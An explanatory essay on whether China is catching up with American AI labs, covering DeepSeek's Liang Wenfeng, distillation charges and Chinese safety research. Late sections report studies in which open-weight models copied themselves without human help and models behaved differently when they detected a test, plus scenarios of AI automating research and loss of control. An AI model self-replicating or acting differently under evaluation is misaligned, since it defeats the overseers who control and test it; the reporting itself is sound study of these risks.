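The measurement most favourable to China comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". In March, the best American model led by 2.7 percent (Business Today, 2026) on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

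A percentage means little on this scale because it has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That lead is narrow, but the ratings measure which answers people like, and people can like two models' answers equally even when only one of the models could finish a hard engineering task. Epoch's and CAISI's tests are therefore better evidence about catching up.

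If those tests are right, Chinese models were already near Liang's six-month target when he set it. He may have had a harder comparison in mind. In the transcript, an investor asks about catching up with models called "Office" and "MIS", which are probably mishearings of Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Mythos. (The Low Down takes "MIS" for DeepSeek's own training software, but that doesn't fit a question about catching up.) Liang calls matching "Office" a fairly certain goal and matching "MIS" only a goal. He also expects a large gap with a bigger American model that its maker had not released. He thinks DeepSeek would need a model with about 150 billion active parameters to close that gap, and could start training one at the end of 2026 at the earliest. Epoch and CAISI compare only models that the public can use, so their figures leave out the best unreleased models.

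A lag measured in months can also shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. Epoch AI later compared open-weight with closed models since January 2026 and found an average lag of only four months, or eight points on its index. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In the December data, the best American model was already about nine points ahead of the best Chinese one, so the gap in capability had hardly changed. The lag in months was shorter largely because the leading models were improving faster. Liang could reach his three months this way without DeepSeek narrowing the gap in capability. All these measurements also date from May 2026 or earlier, before American companies released several stronger models.

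### The charge of copying

American companies have another explanation for how close DeepSeek has come, which is distillation, or training on another model's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, whose terms forbid distillation to build competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek.

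DeepSeek's researchers had answered OpenAI's charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published their paper on R1. They told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-written text.

The charge is awkward for Liang in particular, because he had said that imitation was what held China back. He also had a motive to copy, since a rival's answers are a cheap substitute for expert labelling, which he told the investors cost as much in China as in America and was more than DeepSeek could easily pay. But he also said that half of his core researchers were labelling data, which would be strange if copying had met the need. Copied answers also can't account for the memory savings in V2, which came from a new design that DeepSeek published.

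If copying did help, catching up depends on the leader's choices, because a follower can collect answers only from a model it can use. If a company kept its best system for its own researchers, followers could not copy it this way.

### Whether anyone can keep AI to themselves

Xi says that no country should monopolise AI, and Liang thinks such a monopoly is impossible. In May 2023 he told 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that no company could quickly build a crushing technical lead, because everyone was working from published papers and code. He predicted that both large and small companies would have their own language models within about a year, and many did. In 2024 he said that the protection closed models give is "temporary" and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up.

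Liang told the investors that AI may one day account for a tenth or more of the world economy, and that a market that large would attract too many challengers for one company to hold it. He argued that a company aiming to take five percent of world GDP would lose to one content with one percent, which would in turn lose to one content with 0.1 percent, until the share was too small to sustain a company. Liang said history would abandon DeepSeek if it tried to keep all the gains, and he thought OpenAI had made that mistake.

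This argument works if the cheaper rival offers roughly the same thing. Customers won't switch to a cheaper model that can't do the job, and Liang compared models to cars, which people judge against others at the same price. The argument is also about profit, and a company could charge modest prices while being years ahead in what its models can do. A government might care more about that lead than about the income.

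Liang himself made the best objection in 2024, when he said that there are no secrets in technology, "but replication requires time and cost". He gave Nvidia as an example of a company whose lead remained wide for that reason. DeepSeek's business depends on the same fact. Liang sets prices so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months, which he equates with a sixfold profit. He isn't worried that others will run his published models and undercut him, because they cannot match his costs even with all the details. DeepSeek can afford to give its models away partly because its know-how is hard to transfer.

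Liang does not expect many companies to survive. He counted three serious developers in the United States and thought three or four would be enough for China. In 2023, he said he wanted to avoid having a few companies control the technology. Having only three or four developers would come close to that, although open weights would reduce their control.

His forecast for AGI also makes the argument harder to defend. Liang describes progress as a staircase. Models learned to reason step by step, then to act as agents, and next they must learn continually. A new employee learns how a company works in two months and knows who "Xiao Wang" is when the boss asks for him, but today's AI needs to have it all explained. He thinks a model that can learn like that will be able to do research and develop its own successor. He expects robots to come after that, because the AI can do most of the work of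 inventing them. DeepSeek already wants each model to be useful to its own developers first, so that they can build the next one sooner.

Liang expects this to be gradual, with no single moment of takeoff, but also "non-linear", because AI will speed up the research that improves it. He does not say how that would affect the gap. If two labs are six months apart and both improve at a steady rate, the follower stays the same distance behind. But if each improvement makes the next one come faster, those six months cover more and more progress, and the leader pulls away even if the follower repeats every step on time. Liang names time as one of only three lasting differences between AI companies, along with cost and user experience, but he treats a few months' delay as a commercial disadvantage. He seems to assume, as ChinaTalk notes, that future systems will be open. The dangers of AGI did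 not come up in his four hours with the investors.

Liang has one reason to think a lab with few chips could get there first. Nobody has yet found a way to make continual learning work, and he says looking for one takes ideas more than hardware. He calls the search a lucky dip that anyone can try. But the lab that found the method would still need chips to make the most of it, because AI systems that do research run on the same hardware as the models they improve. Liang estimates that DeepSeek has about a twentieth of the chips the Americans have.

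## How Chinese researchers and safety experts see the race

Chinese scientists and policy scholars disagree about AI more openly than officials do. Some doubt that China can take the lead within five years. Several of the most senior worry less about which country is ahead than about whether people will be able to control the AI it builds. Much of what outsiders know about these views comes from Concordia AI. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), a talk by a Concordia AI staff member, describes the organization as a Beijing-based social enterprise.

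### Concordia AI and its counts

Concordia's main publication, *State of AI Safety in China*, first came out in October 2023, with later issues in May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. Concordia works from public material such as regulations, technical standards, research papers, speeches and company documents. It sorts them under five headings, listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025): domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert views and corporate governance.

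Chinese research on the safety of frontier models has grown fast. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia found nearly 15 technical papers a month and 11 key research groups. The 2026 issue counts 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 the previous June, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). There are now 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-wrote about one paper in ten. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, guesses in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that English-speaking countries produce 50 to a few hundred such papers a month.

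Companies have moved more slowly. Concordia found that five of the ten major Chinese developers it reviewed had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model, though not for every release.

The Chinese government has been active in making domestic AI rules, mostly to address existing dangers. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the country's main AI standards body set up a working group on AI safety in 2026, and a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its benchmark. The government also banned AI companions for minors. A report on AI agents proposed eight new standards. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes them as mainly about problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, with some measures to limit what agents may do on their own.

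The main development abroad came in May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI after a two-year freeze. AI Safety in China reported the expert reaction in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. At their September summit, the two governments agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence" and open a channel for reporting incidents. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

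These reports are good evidence of what Chinese institutions publish and which rules they adopt, but much weaker evidence of what the leadership intends. The count of fifty-seven papers a month does not show whether the papers influence the Politburo. Concordia also looks for safety work, so its readers see a great deal of it and little of the far larger effort to build and sell AI. And it operates in Beijing, where an organisation that offended the authorities would not stay open for long.

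Concordia AI does publish unflattering results, though. Its risk monitor scores 47 Chinese and American models for capability and safety, and the open-weight models, mostly Chinese, do worse on safety than the closed ones, mostly American. Labenz, whose podcast Anthropic sponsors, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all of the American advantage. A May 2026 headline in the archive of Concordia's *AI Safety in China* described safeguards against misuse as improving "while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates".

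### Can China catch up?

The people who build Chinese models are less confident than the state media. In January 2026, leading researchers from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent and Moonshot met in Beijing to discuss the state of the field, including how China compared with the United States. Ding recommended the discussion to English readers in *ChinAI #343*. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20 percent at most. He reasoned that American labs could devote a huge amount of compute to research on the next generation, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers.

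Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned that the gap might even be widening. He said Chinese successes with open-weight models had made people feel good, but that comparison left out most American models because they were closed. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful. He argued that once someone makes a discovery, Chinese teams quickly reproduce it and often improve parts of it, as they did with electric cars.

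Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, supports Yao's argument. He told the Shanghai newspaper *Liberation Daily* in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was development "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed, not an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1". The original breakthroughs were backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, and the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Poo thinks progress like R1's "may have a more significant impact" than the first invention (as translated in CSET's *Mu-ming Poo*), and he sees it as a historic Chinese strength.

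This is nearly the reverse of what Liang Wenfeng said in 2024, when he called imitation the real gap. Poo and Lin could both be right, since Lin was asked who would have the best AI company, while Poo is interested in who gets the most out of the technology. A country could stay a year behind at the frontier and still gain more from AI than the leader if its factories and hospitals adopted it sooner. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of the constraints on their industry and partly because Beijing wants them to.

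Poo's view makes a lead in invention look less valuable, but it depends on the "1" being available to others. OpenAI started selling o1, the model that Poo compares with R1, months before R1 appeared, so everyone knew that a model could be trained to reason at length. If OpenAI had kept o1 for its own staff, Chinese teams would have had to discover that themselves.

### Is it a race that someone wins?

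China's best-known policy scholars generally say that AI should not be a race. Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote that AI governance "must not become a tool for technological rivalry". *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (Liang Zheng, 2025) contrasts China's Action Plan with the White House plan released three days earlier, which had "Winning the Race" in its title.

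Liang Zheng also believes that AI is "fast approaching" a technological singularity, the point at which progress becomes uncontrollable and irreversible, and concludes that countries urgently need to cooperate. Americans who expect something similar often conclude instead that their country must get there first. Liang Zheng does not discuss what would happen if one country reached it well before the others.

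Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, made a more practical complaint at an event in Paris in February 2025. She said that relations between the two countries were getting worse just as the science was advancing quickly, and that this was hurting efforts to manage the risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that one of China's seven most senior officials had warned against unrestrained competition in AI at Davos a few weeks earlier. Fu's complaint was therefore politically safe to make.

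Yan Xuetong, a Tsinghua scholar of international relations, is closer to the American way of thinking. He has argued since before the chatbot boom that digital technology is at the centre of the rivalry between China and the United States. But he expected an "uneasy peace" rather than an outright victory for either country.

Hardly any prominent Chinese expert argues in public that an early lead in AI could become decisive. The best-known version of that argument is *AI 2027*, an American scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and a leading company extends its lead while Washington and Beijing race each other. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who has written a great deal on AI safety whether colleagues read it. The professor said no, because it was "too political". This is only one conversation, but it suggests why Chinese experts rarely make the argument. A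 Chinese academic who wrote that the first country to automate AI research might dominate the rest would be either admitting that America could win or proposing that China should, and neither fits with Beijing's diplomacy.

Worries about corporate monopoly are easier to express. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, told a panel at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI's benefits might go to fewer and fewer companies, which could then "monopolize or push others around". He had become more optimistic because of DeepSeek, whose cheap, open models he called "a Chinese answer".

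### Does loss of control change the answer?

Chinese leaders have long said that AI must be "controllable", but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that for years the context suggested they meant national security and state control over AI, rather than what safety researchers mean by the word. It traces the scientific concern to people such as Gao Wen, a leading computer scientist who wrote and lectured about catastrophic risks before most officials mentioned them. The first hint that such worries had reached policy came in September 2021, when an expert committee advising the science ministry, chaired by Tsinghua professor Xue Lan, issued a set of ethical norms.

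In May 2024, Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* with Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the internet company Baidu. With Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, they warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Xue, Yao and Zhang had also met Western scientists in Beijing that March and agreed on a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

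That red line matters for the race as well as for safety, because keeping humans involved in every step of self-improvement would make a runaway lead less likely. A runaway lead would still be possible, since people could approve each step very quickly. The rule would also need some means of checking compliance, because a lab that secretly broke it would gain most when everyone else was following it.

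Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that people could lose control of AI if it repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Yao and Zhang signed an international statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. On this view, a country that built a system it couldn't control would not have won the race, so it makes little sense to ask who will win.

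Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, accepts the danger but not the remedy. He spoke on the same panel as Feng at Wuzhen, and appears as Victor Chen in Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*. He said people and AI would enjoy a "honeymoon" for three to five years, when companies should spread the technology. Over five to ten years, AI would start replacing workers, and companies should warn the public which jobs would go first. In ten to twenty years, it might replace most jobs and shake the social order, and companies would have to act as "guardians of humanity".

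Chen raised the question of whether anyone could slow this down and answered, "Not really." He said some company would always push ahead, because the large profits come from replacing human labour. He called himself an optimist about technology and a pessimist about society.

Chen's argument shows only that no single company can stop the others. That is a reason for governments to act together, and Chen did not say why they would fail. The Chinese government delayed chatbot launches for about six months in 2023 while it wrote the rules, according to Labenz, so it can slow its own companies when it wants to.

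Whether it wants to do so over loss of control is less clear. AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The internet regulator's latest safety framework, from September 2026, recognises the risk. But Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, began an essay that month with political security and the danger of fabricated videos of leaders. Lee takes this as evidence that the main Chinese debate is between speed and the Communist Party's control over information and society.

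Concern about control is also in tension with the Chinese case for sharing. Open-weight models are China's best answer so far to monopoly, but nobody can recall them once they are released. Labenz found Chinese researchers and officials fairly relaxed about this. China regulates the services that companies build on a model, and the authorities can have a dangerous model taken down and put pressure on the cloud companies that run it. Other governments mostly can't do that, so a model that Beijing could contain at home would remain available abroad. By late October 2026 China had introduced new AI export controls of its own, though Concordia said in its headline that they were "not the end of open weight".

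### What people can say in public

All this evidence comes from a country that censors political speech. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomes dialogue with Chinese scientists but argues that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain what individual scientists and companies can do. The constraints extend to Chinese models such as Kimi K3, which avoided answering when the rights group HRIC (2026) asked it what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989. McGuire goes further in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* and predicts that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith.

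Independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", according to Nick Corvino, a writer quoted in EconoTimes, so most safety research happens in universities and state-backed institutes.

The objection is sound but applies to some statements more than others. Liang Zheng's column appeared through Xinhua and matches the official line, so it reveals little about his private views. Tang had no such reason to say that the gap might be widening, especially just after his company had listed on the stock market, and Chen's prediction of mass unemployment did not help DeepSeek.

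Technical papers are better evidence still, because they take months of work and other people can check them. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could make working copies of themselves without human help. Meta's Llama succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen in nine out of ten. A team that only wanted to please the authorities would probably not have chosen to show that the Chinese model was more worrying. Other Chinese groups have studied whether models behave differently when they detect a test, and how to switch off the parts of a model that hold hazardous knowledge. These papers show that the researchers take the problem seriously, but not that anyone with power over a Chinese lab does. Lee thinks the people who study frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

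Company commitments are the weakest part of the reply. Seventeen Chinese companies made safety pledges through an industry alliance, and Zhipu had signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that companies have not fulfilled all their commitments and that DeepSeek did not join a second round. One possible explanation, which Labenz heard, is that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and would feel presumptuous publishing their own.

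The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result, and nine had one by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Concordia's figure of five companies out of ten is much higher, but it counts any company that has published at least one evaluation, and SemiAnalysis includes years when few developers anywhere published such tests. Companies may also test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does.

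There are some recent signs of change. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that it is getting harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor concern. Concordia's autumn newsletters covered a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. A staged release is stronger evidence of change than a pledge, because a company trying to catch up loses time by holding a model back.
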